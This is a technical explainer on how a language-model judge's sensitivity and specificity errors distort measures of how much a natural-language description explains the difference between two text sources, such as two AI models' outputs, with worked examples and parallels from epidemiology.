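# How language-model judge errors distort estimates of how much a description explains

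## How a description's share of a difference is measured

Researchers who compare two bodies of text, such as the answers of a new AI model and those of its predecessor, now leave much of the reading to language models. The models produce a list of short descriptions, such as "mentions family" or "gives more safety warnings", each of which holds more often on one side than on the other. A description's explained share is the percentage of the whole difference that it accounts for. That percentage is based on thousands of yes-or-no decisions about individual texts. In practice, another language model makes nearly all of these decisions, and some of them are wrong. The errors distort the percentage, much as a medical test's errors distort an estimate of how many people have a disease.

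The two sides of a comparison are called *sources* A and B. A *description* is a sentence that can be true or false of a single sample, such as "mentions family". The phrase "is more varied" doesn't count as a description, because variety is a property of a collection of samples.

### Proposing and checking

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that most current systems follow. Its system showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, five samples from each source and had it complete a sentence about how one group differs from the other. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions. Many were poor because each was based on only ten texts, so a second model tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of samples, one from each source. The system kept the five that best distinguished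 the sources.

On 54 datasets for which people had already written a description, a smaller GPT-3 without fine-tuning came equal or close to the human version in 4 cases. Adding the check raised this to 17, and fine-tuning and a larger GPT-3 raised it further to 41.

A year later, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a goal to the proposing model's input, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from patients' reports. The checking model, Google's Flan-T5, classified one text at a time by whether the description was true of it. The system then discarded every candidate description for which the difference between the sources was not statistically significant (a p-value above 0.001).

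Newer systems vary how descriptions are proposed and tested. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change. They typically propose each description from 20 paired responses, then test it on responses to new prompts, with the model that wrote each response hidden. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, get candidate descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of nameable features. They still have a language model check each candidate on every response. In their results, Grok-4 invites further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other frontier models and clarifies ambiguities 20 points more often.

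A bad proposal costs little, because the check can discard it. A bad check goes straight into the reported number.

### Verdicts, true labels and the judge's error rates

The checking model is the *judge*, and its yes or no answer for one description on one sample is a *verdict*. The *true label* is the answer that careful human readers would settle on for the same description and sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also treat human judgment as the truth, and assume that readers either agree or have a fixed rule for resolving disagreement. But two people can disagree over whether a text about a beloved dog "mentions family", however carefully they read it.

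Given true labels, two rates describe the judge:

- Sensitivity is the probability of a yes verdict when the true label is yes.
- Specificity is the probability of a no verdict when the true label is no.

Take a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90. Out of 100 texts that do mention family, it says yes to 80 and misses 20. Out of 100 that do not, it correctly says no to 90 and wrongly says yes to 10. Youden's J combines the two rates in one number:

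J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that says yes equally often whether or not the right answer is yes has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that J can fall as low as −1, when a judge is always wrong and reversing its answers would make it perfect.

Accuracy, the fraction of verdicts that are right, is a more familiar measure but can be misleading. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% broke a policy. One judge had sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.85, so J = 0.61. A second had sensitivity 0.57 and specificity 0.92, so J = 0.49. The second judge missed over 40% of the violations, but it was more accurate overall, 90% to 85%, because more than nine in ten responses were harmless and it did better on those.

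### From human labels to verdicts

The *rate gap* is the share of A's samples for which a description holds, minus the share of B's. In their 2023 work Zhong and colleagues call this quantity the validity of a description h and define it as

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over samples x from A − average of T(h, x) over samples x from B

Here T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of x. Three crowdworkers rated how certain they were, and T is the average of their answers. If every T is either 0 or 1, V equals the true rate gap.

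Human labels are expensive. Each new description needs its own labels on samples from both sources, and Zhong and colleagues could not afford to label a whole corpus even for one description. So their system computes a substitute:

V′(h) = average of T′(h, x) over A − average of T′(h, x) over B

The only new symbol is T′, the judge's answer, which replaces the crowdworkers'. The judge's errors enter the calculation here, and no later step removes them. Zhong and colleagues knew the substitute was imperfect and fine-tuned Flan-T5 on extra crowdworker answers to bring its answers closer to T. They also withheld half of each corpus from the system so that evaluators could test its discoveries on new texts. V′ comes from the other half, which the system had already searched for ideas.

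Suppose "mentions family" truly holds for 40% of A's samples and 20% of B's. Its true rate gap is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Whether that gap is large depends on how much A and B differ overall.

### The size of the whole difference

A convenient measure of the whole is total variation distance. Take any set S of possible texts and compare the probability that a sample from A falls in S with the probability that a sample from B does. Total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets, the definition that *DOCTOR* (2021) uses in its proofs:

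TV(A, B) = maximum over all S of | P(sample from A is in S) − P(sample from B is in S) |

Every description picks out a set, namely the texts of which it is true. Its true rate gap is therefore one of the differences over which the maximum runs, and cannot exceed the maximum. This gives a share that stays between 0 and 100% when the gap favours A:

explained share = true rate gap ÷ total variation distance

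Nobody can search all sets of texts, but there is a way round. Mix equal numbers of samples from A and B, and have a classifier guess where each came from. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the fact that the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½ − ½ TV. Turned around:

TV = 2 × (accuracy of the best classifier) − 1

The distance is 0 when accuracy is 50%, the level of chance, and 1 when accuracy is 100%. If the best classifier gets 75% right, the distance is 0.50, and "mentions family" has an explained share of 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40%.

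Using the description as a classifier gives the same 40%. A rule that guesses A when a text mentions family and B otherwise is right on 40% of A's samples and 80% of B's, or 60% overall. That is 10 points better than a coin flip. The best classifier is 25 points better, and 10 is 40% of 25.

The weak point is the word "best". A trained classifier is only some classifier, and Tao and colleagues show that its accuracy on fresh samples yields a lower bound on the distance. The shortfall is twice the classifier's excess error. Since the distance sits in the denominator, a weak classifier understates the total and overstates every share measured against it:

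| Classifier's accuracy | Estimated total | Apparent share of "mentions family" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (best possible) | 0.50 | 40% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 100% |

In the last row the classifier is no better than the description, which then seems to explain everything. None of this involves the judge; the true labels could be flawless. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data Tao and colleagues also prove that the estimate is more accurate when the two distributions lie further apart. If text behaves similarly, shares of subtle differences between near-identical models are the ones to distrust most. (Testing the classifier on its own training samples brings the opposite danger, since a classifier that has memorised them looks better than it is and inflates the total.)

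To measure how much of the total a set of descriptions captures, the same formula can be applied to the accuracy of a classifier that uses all of them. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build such a classifier by prompting a language model to turn each description into a 0/1 feature and fitting a logistic regression on all the features together. The shares of single descriptions do not add up to the share of the set, because descriptions overlap. For example, "mentions family" and "mentions a parent" are true of many of the same texts.

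### Other ways to define the share

Dividing a rate gap by total variation distance is one of several possible measures, and the field has not agreed on any. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) knew of no accepted metrics for explanations of distribution shifts. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) still found no established criteria for judging descriptions of how two models differ. Part of the difficulty is that text has no agreed units of variation, as *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes.

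Kempf and colleagues also object to the rate gap. Their judge compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the described behaviour as stronger in the model that the description names, stronger in the other model, or absent from both. They call the fraction of pairs where the behaviour appears its frequency, f, and the fraction of those pairs that point to the named model its accuracy. The fraction of all pairs that point to the named model, minus the fraction that point to the other, is f × (2 × accuracy − 1). In one of their tests, on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, a description about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, a net difference of 0.034. A behaviour that appeared in every pair with an accuracy of 51.7% would have the same net difference. The first behaviour is a rare but unmistakable sign of a dangerous model and the second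 is close to noise, but an explained share built on rate gaps cannot distinguish them either.

**AUC.** Pope and colleagues have their judge give a score from 0 to 100 and report the AUC (area under the curve): the probability that a random sample from one source scores higher than a random sample from the other, with ties counting half. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues ranked its candidates by a closely related figure, computed on pairs. For a yes-or-no description the arithmetic is simple:

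AUC = ½ + ½ × rate gap = 0.60 for "mentions family"

Chance is 0.50, so 2 × AUC − 1 recovers the gap of 0.20. The denominator is harder to determine, because when the total variation distance is 0.50, the best achievable AUC can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.875, depending on how the evidence is spread over easy and hard texts. The same rescaling turns those limits into 0.50 and 0.75, so the description's share is between 27% and 40%.

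**Squared distances.** The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. Its square is

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies MMD to language model outputs to test whether a company's interface serves the model it advertises. *Sample What You Say* (2026) shows that if k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of squared differences between outcome probabilities. "Mentions family" has two outcomes, and the probability of each differs by 0.20 between the sources, so it scores 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08. The best classifier's guess can also be treated as a yes-or-no property. Its rate differs by 0.50 between the sources, so it scores 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50. The score for "mentions family" is 16% of the classifier's score.

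So the same description on the same data explains 40% of the difference if the distances are unsquared and 16% if they are squared. The name "MMD" doesn't show which was used, because *Model Equality Testing* uses it for the squared quantity and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) uses it for the unsquared one. Squaring shrinks small differences the most. According to *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), if a fraction ε of one source's samples come from a different distribution, the squared discrepancy scales with ε², so halving ε cuts the discrepancy to a quarter.

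**PercentExplained.** Kulinski and Inouye explain a difference by a map T that moves samples from the source distribution towards the target, for example by adding or removing words. Their score is

PercentExplained = [ W₂²(source, target) − W₂²(T(source), target) ] ÷ W₂²(source, target)

W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the samples of one distribution must move to match the other. The score equals 1 minus the fraction of squared distance that remains. The paper that introduced the score compares it to R², the share of variance that a regression explains. A score of 75% means that the distance itself has halved, because a quarter of the squared distance remains.

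The share explained depends heavily on which changes the map is allowed to make. To turn comments about women into comments about men, Kulinski and Inouye added "man" and "men" and removed "woman". Changing those three words explained 2.6% of the difference when every comment had to shift by the same amount, and 10.8% when each comment could shift in its own way. An overall score can also hide weaker results for some groups. In *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined a map from low earners to high earners that closed 87% of the distance overall but 73.6% among women. The map did this partly by changing people's recorded sex.

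PercentExplained is awkward to apply to the descriptions that a propose-then-check system produces, because a description is not a map. For example, "mentions family" doesn't specify how to rewrite a text that doesn't mention family.

**Reweighting.** This method leaves the texts alone and changes how much each one counts. Give B's samples new weights so that the description becomes as common in B as in A, then measure the difference that is left:

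reweighting share = 1 − TV(A, reweighted B) ÷ TV(A, B)

Each weight is the target rate divided by the current rate, a formula that *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) derives for any yes-or-no attribute. B's texts that mention family get a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2, and the others get 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. *The Gap on GAP* (2020) similarly balances two sets of texts to test language systems for gender bias. Economists use a similar method to divide the wealth gap between Black and white Americans into a part due to income and a remainder, as in *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (2024).

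Reweighting can give a very different share from the rate gap. Suppose that 75% of A's texts and 25% of B's contain a numbered list, regardless of whether they mention family. The best classifier then uses only lists and is right 75% of the time, so the total is still 0.50. "Mentions family" still has a rate gap of 0.20 and therefore a 40% share. But reweighting B to match A on family leaves the difference in lists unchanged, so the remaining distance is still 0.50 and the reweighting share is zero.

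In other data the two methods agree. Suppose the texts that mention family are alike in both sources. Of the remaining texts, half of A's are poems, half of B's are recipes, and the others are letters that could have come from either source. The total difference is again 0.50. Reweighting B reduces it to 0.30, a share of 40%. This is the highest share reweighting can give with these rates and this total, because changing the weights moves B by only 0.20.

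The share also depends on which source is reweighted. In the example with poems and recipes, reweighting A to match B, instead of the reverse, leaves a difference of 0.40 and lowers the share from 40% to 20%, although the texts are the same. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) constructs similar cases, in which the unexplained part of a gap depends on which group is the reference. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) lets the analyst choose the common distribution that both sides should match. A reweighting share therefore means little unless its author also states which source was reweighted.

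## Errors that are the same for both sources shrink the explained share

The 40% share of "mentions family" assumes true labels. Replacing them with a judge's verdicts lowers the share, even if the judge treats both sources alike. Judge error is *source-independent* when the judge misses the same fraction of A's family texts as of B's, and wrongly labels the same fraction of each source's other texts as mentioning family. Epidemiologists call this non-differential error.

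### From the true rate to the judged rate

A yes verdict can arise in two ways: the text mentions family and the judge notices, or the text doesn't and the judge says yes anyway. If r is the true rate, then

judged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity) = J × r + false-positive rate

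Lee and colleagues derive the same formula for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. Under source-independent error, A and B have the same J and the same false-positive rate. Subtracting B's judged rate from A's therefore cancels the false-positive rate:

judged gap = J × true gap

Of 100 texts from A, 40 mention family. The judge labels 32 of these as mentioning family, along with 6 of the other 60. Of 100 texts from B, 20 mention family, and the judge labels 16 of these and 8 of the other 80 as mentioning it. The judged rates are 38% and 24%, so the gap is 0.14 instead of 0.20. The total discrepancy stays at 0.50 because the classifier that estimates it uses only the texts and their known sources, not the judge's labels. The explained share therefore falls from 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40% to 0.14 ÷ 0.50 = 28%.

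Both rates are off by only a few points, but in opposite directions. A's 40% falls by 2 points and B's 20% rises by 4. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overstates rates below a certain threshold and understates rates above it. The threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third, which lies between A's rate and B's.

A more lenient judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.75 also has J = 0.70. Its judged rates are 53% and 39%, so the gap is again 0.14. Ratios vary more between judges. A truly mentions family twice as often as B, but the ratio of judged rates is 1.58 with the first judge and only 1.36 with the lenient one.

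How low J falls in practice depends on the task. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two language models judged whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. A true share of 40% would appear as 27% if J were 0.67 and as less than 4% if J were 0.09. Spotting a mention of family is surely easier than marking a biology exam, but judging whether a text "is evasive about risks" may not be.

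A more accurate judge can shrink the explained share more than a less accurate one. Collot and colleagues compared two policy judges. The one with 85% accuracy would reduce a 40% share to 24%, and the one with 90% accuracy would reduce it to 20%.

### Some measures lose more than others

The AUC behaves like the rate gap. It falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and the rescaled value 2 × AUC − 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

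A squared measure shrinks more, because squaring the gap also squares J. When computed from the judge's verdicts, the MMD² of "mentions family" is 0.14² + 0.14² = 0.039 instead of 0.08, and its share is 7.8% instead of 16%. The judge's errors remove about half of the squared score (J² = 0.49), compared with 30% of the unsquared one.

Reweighting can lose even more. Suppose "mentions family" accounts for the entire difference between A and B, so that A's family texts are just like B's family texts and the remaining texts are alike too. The sources then differ only in the proportion of texts that mention family, which is 40% in A and 20% in B, so the total discrepancy is 0.20. With true labels, an analyst can reweight B to raise its family rate to 40%. This removes the difference, so the description explains 100% of it.

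An analyst who has only verdicts must match the judged rates instead. B's texts with a yes verdict get a weight of 0.38 ÷ 0.24 = 1.583, and those with a no verdict get 0.62 ÷ 0.76 = 0.816. Of the 20 texts per hundred in B that really mention family, 16 have a yes verdict and 4 have a no. After reweighting they count as

16 × 1.583 + 4 × 0.816 = 25.3 + 3.3 = 28.6

B's judged rate now equals A's, but its true rate has risen only from 20% to 28.6%. A gap of 0.114 remains, so the explained share is 1 − 0.114 ÷ 0.20 = 43%.

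Two losses combine here. The analyst moves the judged rate by 14 points when the true rate needed to move by 20, and a third of the texts that gain weight (8 of every 24) do not mention family at all. If r is the true rate and p the judged rate in the source that the analyst reweights, the credit for a description that truly explains everything is

credit = J² × r(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 0.49 × 0.16 ÷ 0.1824 = 0.43

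This is the squared correlation between verdicts and true labels within that source. Matching A to B instead gives a credit of 50%, although both directions give 100% with true labels.

Judge errors shrink the credit most when the description is rarely true. If only 2% of B's texts truly mentioned family, 86% of the judge's yes verdicts on those texts would be false alarms, and the credit would fall to about 10%, although the rate gap would still be 70% of its true size. This matters for safety work, where the behaviours of most interest are often rare.

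The table applies all four measures to the running example, which has a total of 0.50. The reweighting row uses the version with poems and recipes, in which the family texts are alike in both sources.

| Measure | Share with true labels | Share with verdicts | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate gap ÷ total variation distance | 40% | 28% | 70% |
| Rescaled AUC | 27–40% | 19–28% | 70% |
| MMD² | 16% | 7.8% | 49% |
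| Reweighting B to match A | 40% | 17% | 43% |

### Noise cannot separate the sources better

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, explains why source-independent noise never makes the sources look further apart. Suppose a researcher has the true label for every text. She can match the judge's error rates by randomly changing each yes to a no with probability 0.20 and each no to a yes with probability 0.10. Because these probabilities are the same for both sources, the altered labels cannot help anyone guess a text's source better than the true labels do.

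The formal version needs one condition:

P(verdict | true label, source) = P(verdict | true label)

Once the true label is known, in other words, the source makes no further difference to the verdict. Source, true label and verdict then form a Markov chain, and

D(verdicts in A, verdicts in B) ≤ D(true labels in A, true labels in B)

for every D in a large family of measures called f-divergences. The family includes total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures differences in bits.

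The inequality alone allows a loss of zero. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) studies contraction coefficients, which limit the fraction of a difference that can remain after noise. For total variation distance, the coefficient can be found by comparing only the outputs for inputs that are certain, a result that *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) credits to the mathematician Roland Dobrushin. A yes-or-no judge has two such inputs. It outputs yes with probability 0.80 when the true label is yes and 0.10 when it is no, so the coefficient is the difference, 0.70, which equals J.

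Both papers also note that no other f-divergence has a larger coefficient than total variation distance, so J is the maximum for the whole family, and most members have smaller coefficients. For a judge that errs equally often on both kinds of text, *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* gives coefficients of J for total variation distance and J² for KL divergence. In the running example, where the two error rates differ, the KL divergence between A and B is 0.151 bits for the labels and 0.070 bits for the verdicts, which is 46% as large.

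This argument depends on the judge's errors being the same for both sources. Suppose the judge is more inclined to say yes when a text contains a numbered list, and A has more lists. The source then affects the verdict through the lists as well as through the described property. This is source-dependent error, and it can make the judged gap larger than the true one. The judged gap still never exceeds the total discrepancy, because a judge that sees only the text can't separate the sources better than the text allows.

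### What a large remainder can mean

"Mentions family" leaves 60% of the difference unexplained with true labels and 72% with the judge's verdicts. The judge's errors add the extra 12 points. In the case where family accounts for the whole difference, reweighting on verdicts still leaves 57% unexplained, even though no description is missing.

A researcher who reads that 57% as a sign of missing descriptions will ask the proposing model for more, and may well get some that look convincing. Suppose half of all family texts mention a birthday, against 10% of other texts, in both sources. Once we know whether a text is about family, knowing whether it mentions a birthday doesn't help tell the sources apart. But after the analyst reweights B using the judge's noisy verdicts, 26% of A's texts mention a birthday and only 21% of B's do. "Mentions a birthday" then appears to explain part of the remaining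 difference between the sources, because it reflects the part of the family difference that the judge missed.

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago when they asked how much of the link between an exposure and a disease a third factor could explain. Sander Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) showed that when a confounder, a factor related to both exposure and disease, is recorded with errors, analysts can only partly control for it. *Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* discusses how error in one factor can bias the estimates for others, as in the birthday example, even after the analyst adjusts for the factor's recorded values.

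The closest parallel to the explained share comes from research on mediators, factors on the path from a cause to its effect. Researchers might ask, for example, how much of the link between childhood poverty and adult distress runs through adult income. Blakely, McKenzie and Carter (2013), in *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects*, simulated such studies and tracked the "percentage explained", the percentage by which the excess odds ratio (the odds ratio minus 1) falls after adjusting for the mediator. In one simulation, adjusting for the correctly measured mediator lowered the odds ratio from 3.08 to 2.00, so the mediator explained 52%. When the mediator was recorded with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, the odds ratio fell only to 2.89, and the percentage explained dropped to 9%.

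Even with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, the percentage came out about a fifth too low when the mediator was present in half of the people without the outcome, and about half too low when it was present in ten of every eleven. The result for the evenly split mediator fits the reweighting formula well. If r is one half and the judge errs equally in both directions, the credit is exactly J². J is 0.40 at 70% and 0.90 at 95%, so the credits are 0.16 and 0.81. Blakely and colleagues found losses of about that size, although they used a different scale, odds ratios.

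They also simulated errors in the exposure, which correspond to mixing up which texts came from A and which from B. In one run, these errors cut the total odds ratio from 2.89 to 1.48 but lowered the percentage explained only from 47% to 45%, because the total and the explained part shrank together. Judge error shrinks only the explained part, which is why it lowers the percentage so much.

### When errors do not bias towards zero

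A common rule of thumb in epidemiology is that non-differential error biases estimates towards zero. Researchers often take this as reassurance that, if the judge is noisy, the true share must be at least as large as the reported one. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) lists the conditions the rule requires. The error rates must be exactly equal in the groups being compared, since even small differences can produce a substantial bias away from zero. The errors must be independent of errors in other variables. The misclassified variable must have only two levels or meet further conditions, and the error must not interact with other biases, such as biased selection of the sample.

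The rule also describes only the average over many repetitions, so a single study can still overestimate the true value. Jurek and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people in which the true risk ratio was 1.5, the risk without exposure was 1%, half the people were exposed, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80. The average estimate was 1.28, but 19% of the simulated studies gave an estimate above 1.5. Similarly, with 100 texts from each source, the judged gap for "mentions family" would exceed the true gap of 0.20 in about 18% of repetitions, even though it averages 0.14. With 1,000 texts from each, that would happen less than once in 500 repetitions.

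The effect of errors in several variables at once is harder to predict. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) used three studies of cardiovascular risk factors to show that random error in an exposure, a confounder or both can cause underestimates or overestimates.

Error that is the same for both sources can raise the explained share, even when the description has only two levels. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, found that an estimate adjusted for a badly recorded yes-or-no confounder doesn't always lie between the unadjusted estimate and the fully adjusted one. Epidemiologists had assumed since 1980 that it does, but nobody had proved it. In the paper's counterexample, the confounder makes the outcome more likely in the exposed group and less likely in the unexposed group, and it is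 recorded with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0.75. By the paper's counts, adjusting for the true confounder removes 18% of the risk difference, while adjusting for the faulty record removes 24%.

Their counterexample adjusts both groups to the make-up of the whole population, but they proved that the assumption holds when the analyst adjusts one group to match the other, as in reweighting B to match A. This favours matching one source to the other over matching both to a pooled average. The proof covers one outcome at a time, such as how many texts contain a question, so it doesn't directly cover what remains of a total variation distance, which is a maximum over all possible outcomes.

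When the mismeasured variable has more than two levels, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn (2012), in *The role of measurement error and misclassification in mediation analysis*, found that error in a two-level mediator biases the mediated effect towards zero and the remaining direct effect away from zero. With three levels, both biases can reverse, and an estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes a milder version, in which errors between exposure categories overstate the risk in a middle category and understate it in the highest.

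The same thing can happen when a judge rates texts on a scale. Suppose it sorts answers into those with no safety warnings, some or many. The true proportions are 50%, 10% and 40% in A, and 70%, 10% and 20% in B, so "some" is equally common in both. If the judge mistakes a quarter of the "many" answers for "some" in each source, "some" rises to 20% in A and 15% in B, which creates a false gap of 5 points. The judge treats "many" answers the same way whichever model wrote them, but its false-positive rate for the yes-or-no description "gives some warnings" is 11% in A and 6% in B.

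## Errors that differ between sources can inflate, hide or reverse the share

When a judge errs at a different rate on A's texts than on B's, its false positives no longer cancel in the subtraction. The judged gap can then exceed the true one, be zero, or have the wrong sign. Epidemiologists call this kind of error differential.

### The general formula

Let p_A and p_B be the true rates, and give each source its own sensitivity, specificity and J. Each judged rate is still J × true rate + false-positive rate, and the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. Subtracting B's judged rate from A's gives

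judged gap = J_A × p_A − J_B × p_B + (specificity_B − specificity_A)

If the error rates are the same for both sources, this reduces to J × true gap. Rearranging the terms separates the real difference from the artefact:

judged gap = J_B × (p_A − p_B) + p_A × (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) + (1 − p_A) × (specificity_B − specificity_A)

The first term is the shrunken true gap, and the other two come entirely from the judge's errors. The difference in specificity is multiplied by the fraction of A's texts for which the description is false. For a rare behaviour, that fraction is close to 1, so the judged gap includes nearly the whole difference in specificity.

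Suppose the judge's specificity on A falls to 0.75 and nothing else changes. Of 100 texts from A, the judge still labels 32 of the 40 that mention family as mentioning it, but now also 15 of the other 60. A's judged rate is 47% and B's is still 24%. The gap is 0.23, so the explained share is 46%, more than the true 40%.

Suppose the judge is the same, but only 20% of A's texts mention family, as in B. The description now explains nothing, but the judge marks 36% of A's texts and 24% of B's as mentioning family, so the measured gap is 0.12 and the share is 24%. Source-independent error could not produce this result, because it multiplies the true gap by J, and the true gap is zero. A significance test would not reveal the mistake. With 400 texts from each source, a gap of 0.12 has a p-value of about 0.0002, well below the threshold of 0.001 that Zhong and colleagues used in 2023, and the same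 gap in a larger sample would have an even smaller p-value.

The gap can also change sign. If the true rates are again 40% in A and 20% in B, but specificity falls to 0.65 on B instead of A, the judge marks 16 of the 20 family texts in B as mentioning family, along with 28 of the other 80. B's judged rate is then 44% against 38% for A, so the gap is −0.06 and B appears to mention family more often.

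| True rates (A, B) | Specificity (A, B) | Judged rates (A, B) | Judged gap | Judged share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20% | 0.90, 0.90 | 38%, 24% | 0.14 | 28% | 40% |
| 40%, 20% | 0.80, 0.90 | 44%, 24% | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |
| 40%, 20% | 0.75, 0.90 | 47%, 24% | 0.23 | 46% | 40% |
| 20%, 20% | 0.75, 0.90 | 36%, 24% | 0.12 | 24% | 0% |
| 40%, 20% | 0.90, 0.725 | 38%, 38% | 0 | 0% | 40% |
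| 40%, 20% | 0.90, 0.65 | 38%, 44% | −0.06 | wrong sign | 40% |

When specificity on A is 0.80, the estimated share is correct only because the extra false positives happen to raise it by exactly as much as the judge's other errors lower it.

Errors that differ between sources can distort the share even when J is the same for both. Suppose the judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 on A, and sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 on B. J is 0.70 for both, but the judged gap is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, a share of 48%. A check for source-dependent error therefore has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

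### How one rule produces two error rates

A judge that isn't told where each text came from can still make more errors on one source if its verdicts depend on something that differs between sources, such as length, tone or formatting.

Take the earlier example in which 75% of A's texts and 25% of B's contain a numbered list, regardless of whether they mention family. Suppose the judge wrongly says yes to 32.5% of non-family texts that contain a list and to 2.5% of those that don't. Its false-positive rate is then

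- on A: 0.75 × 0.325 + 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.25
- on B: 0.25 × 0.325 + 0.75 × 0.025 = 0.10

These are the specificities of 0.75 and 0.90 that raised the share to 46%. The judge applies the same rule to every text, and the two sources differ only in how many lists they contain.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how much style alone can affect judges' errors. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report or a story. New human annotations of the rewritten texts agreed with the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the true labels had hardly changed. Some judges' error rates still changed. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned by the HarmBench project to detect harmful responses missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories, while its false-alarm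 rate fell from 22% to 14%.

Suppose A writes plainly, B tells stories, and 20% of each source's responses are harmful. With those error rates, the judge would label 35% of A's responses harmful and 24% of B's. The false gap of 0.11 would be 22% of a total discrepancy of 0.50.

Each error rate is based on only 50 responses, so the rise from 12% to 36% represents twelve more errors. Storytelling also raised the miss rate of another safety judge, WildGuard, from 2% to 12%, but slightly lowered LLaMA Guard's. Bullet lists had little effect on any of the four judges tested.

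### Error rates measured model by model

The usual ways of choosing a judge don't reveal this kind of error. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of five models, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. But each simulated judge had the same error rates on all five models. Collot and colleagues list this as an assumption and warn that if a judge favours some models, its estimates can be distorted whatever metric was used to choose it.

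A judge can have a higher J and still be worse for comparing A with B. For example, a judge might have sensitivity 0.95 on both sources, but specificity 0.98 on A and 0.70 on B. Tested on an equal mix of the two, its specificity is 0.82 and its J is 0.77, better than the 0.70 of the judge in the running example. But it labels 39% of A's texts and 43% of B's as positive, which wrongly ranks B above A. Collot and colleagues advise including responses from several models in the labelled set. The analyst must also calculate the error rates for each model separately to expose the problem.

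Fiedler did this for the two small models in his study of exam questions, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. In engineering, the judge Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, so it accepted a larger share of Gemma's wrong answers. Gemma's true lead in accuracy was 0.012, but its judged lead was 0.093, nearly eight times as large. Those error rates would be enough to produce such a lead, because the formula gives a judged gap between 0.06 and 0.16 however accurate the two models are.

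Fiedler proposes the difference in J between models as a warning sign. Here J was 0.34 for Gemma and 0.45 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The interval for the difference in specificity was 0.07 to 0.25. Mistral Large had somewhat higher sensitivity and lower specificity on Gemma's answers, and these differences partly offset each other in J but not in the judged gap.

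In law, the same judge, Mistral Large, estimated Gemma's lead at 0.025, close to the true lead of 0.026. The match was luck. Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by about 39 percentage points, and its J was only about 0.16. With a J that low, error rates that were the same for both models would have shrunk the lead to 0.004. In biology, both judges put the wrong model ahead.

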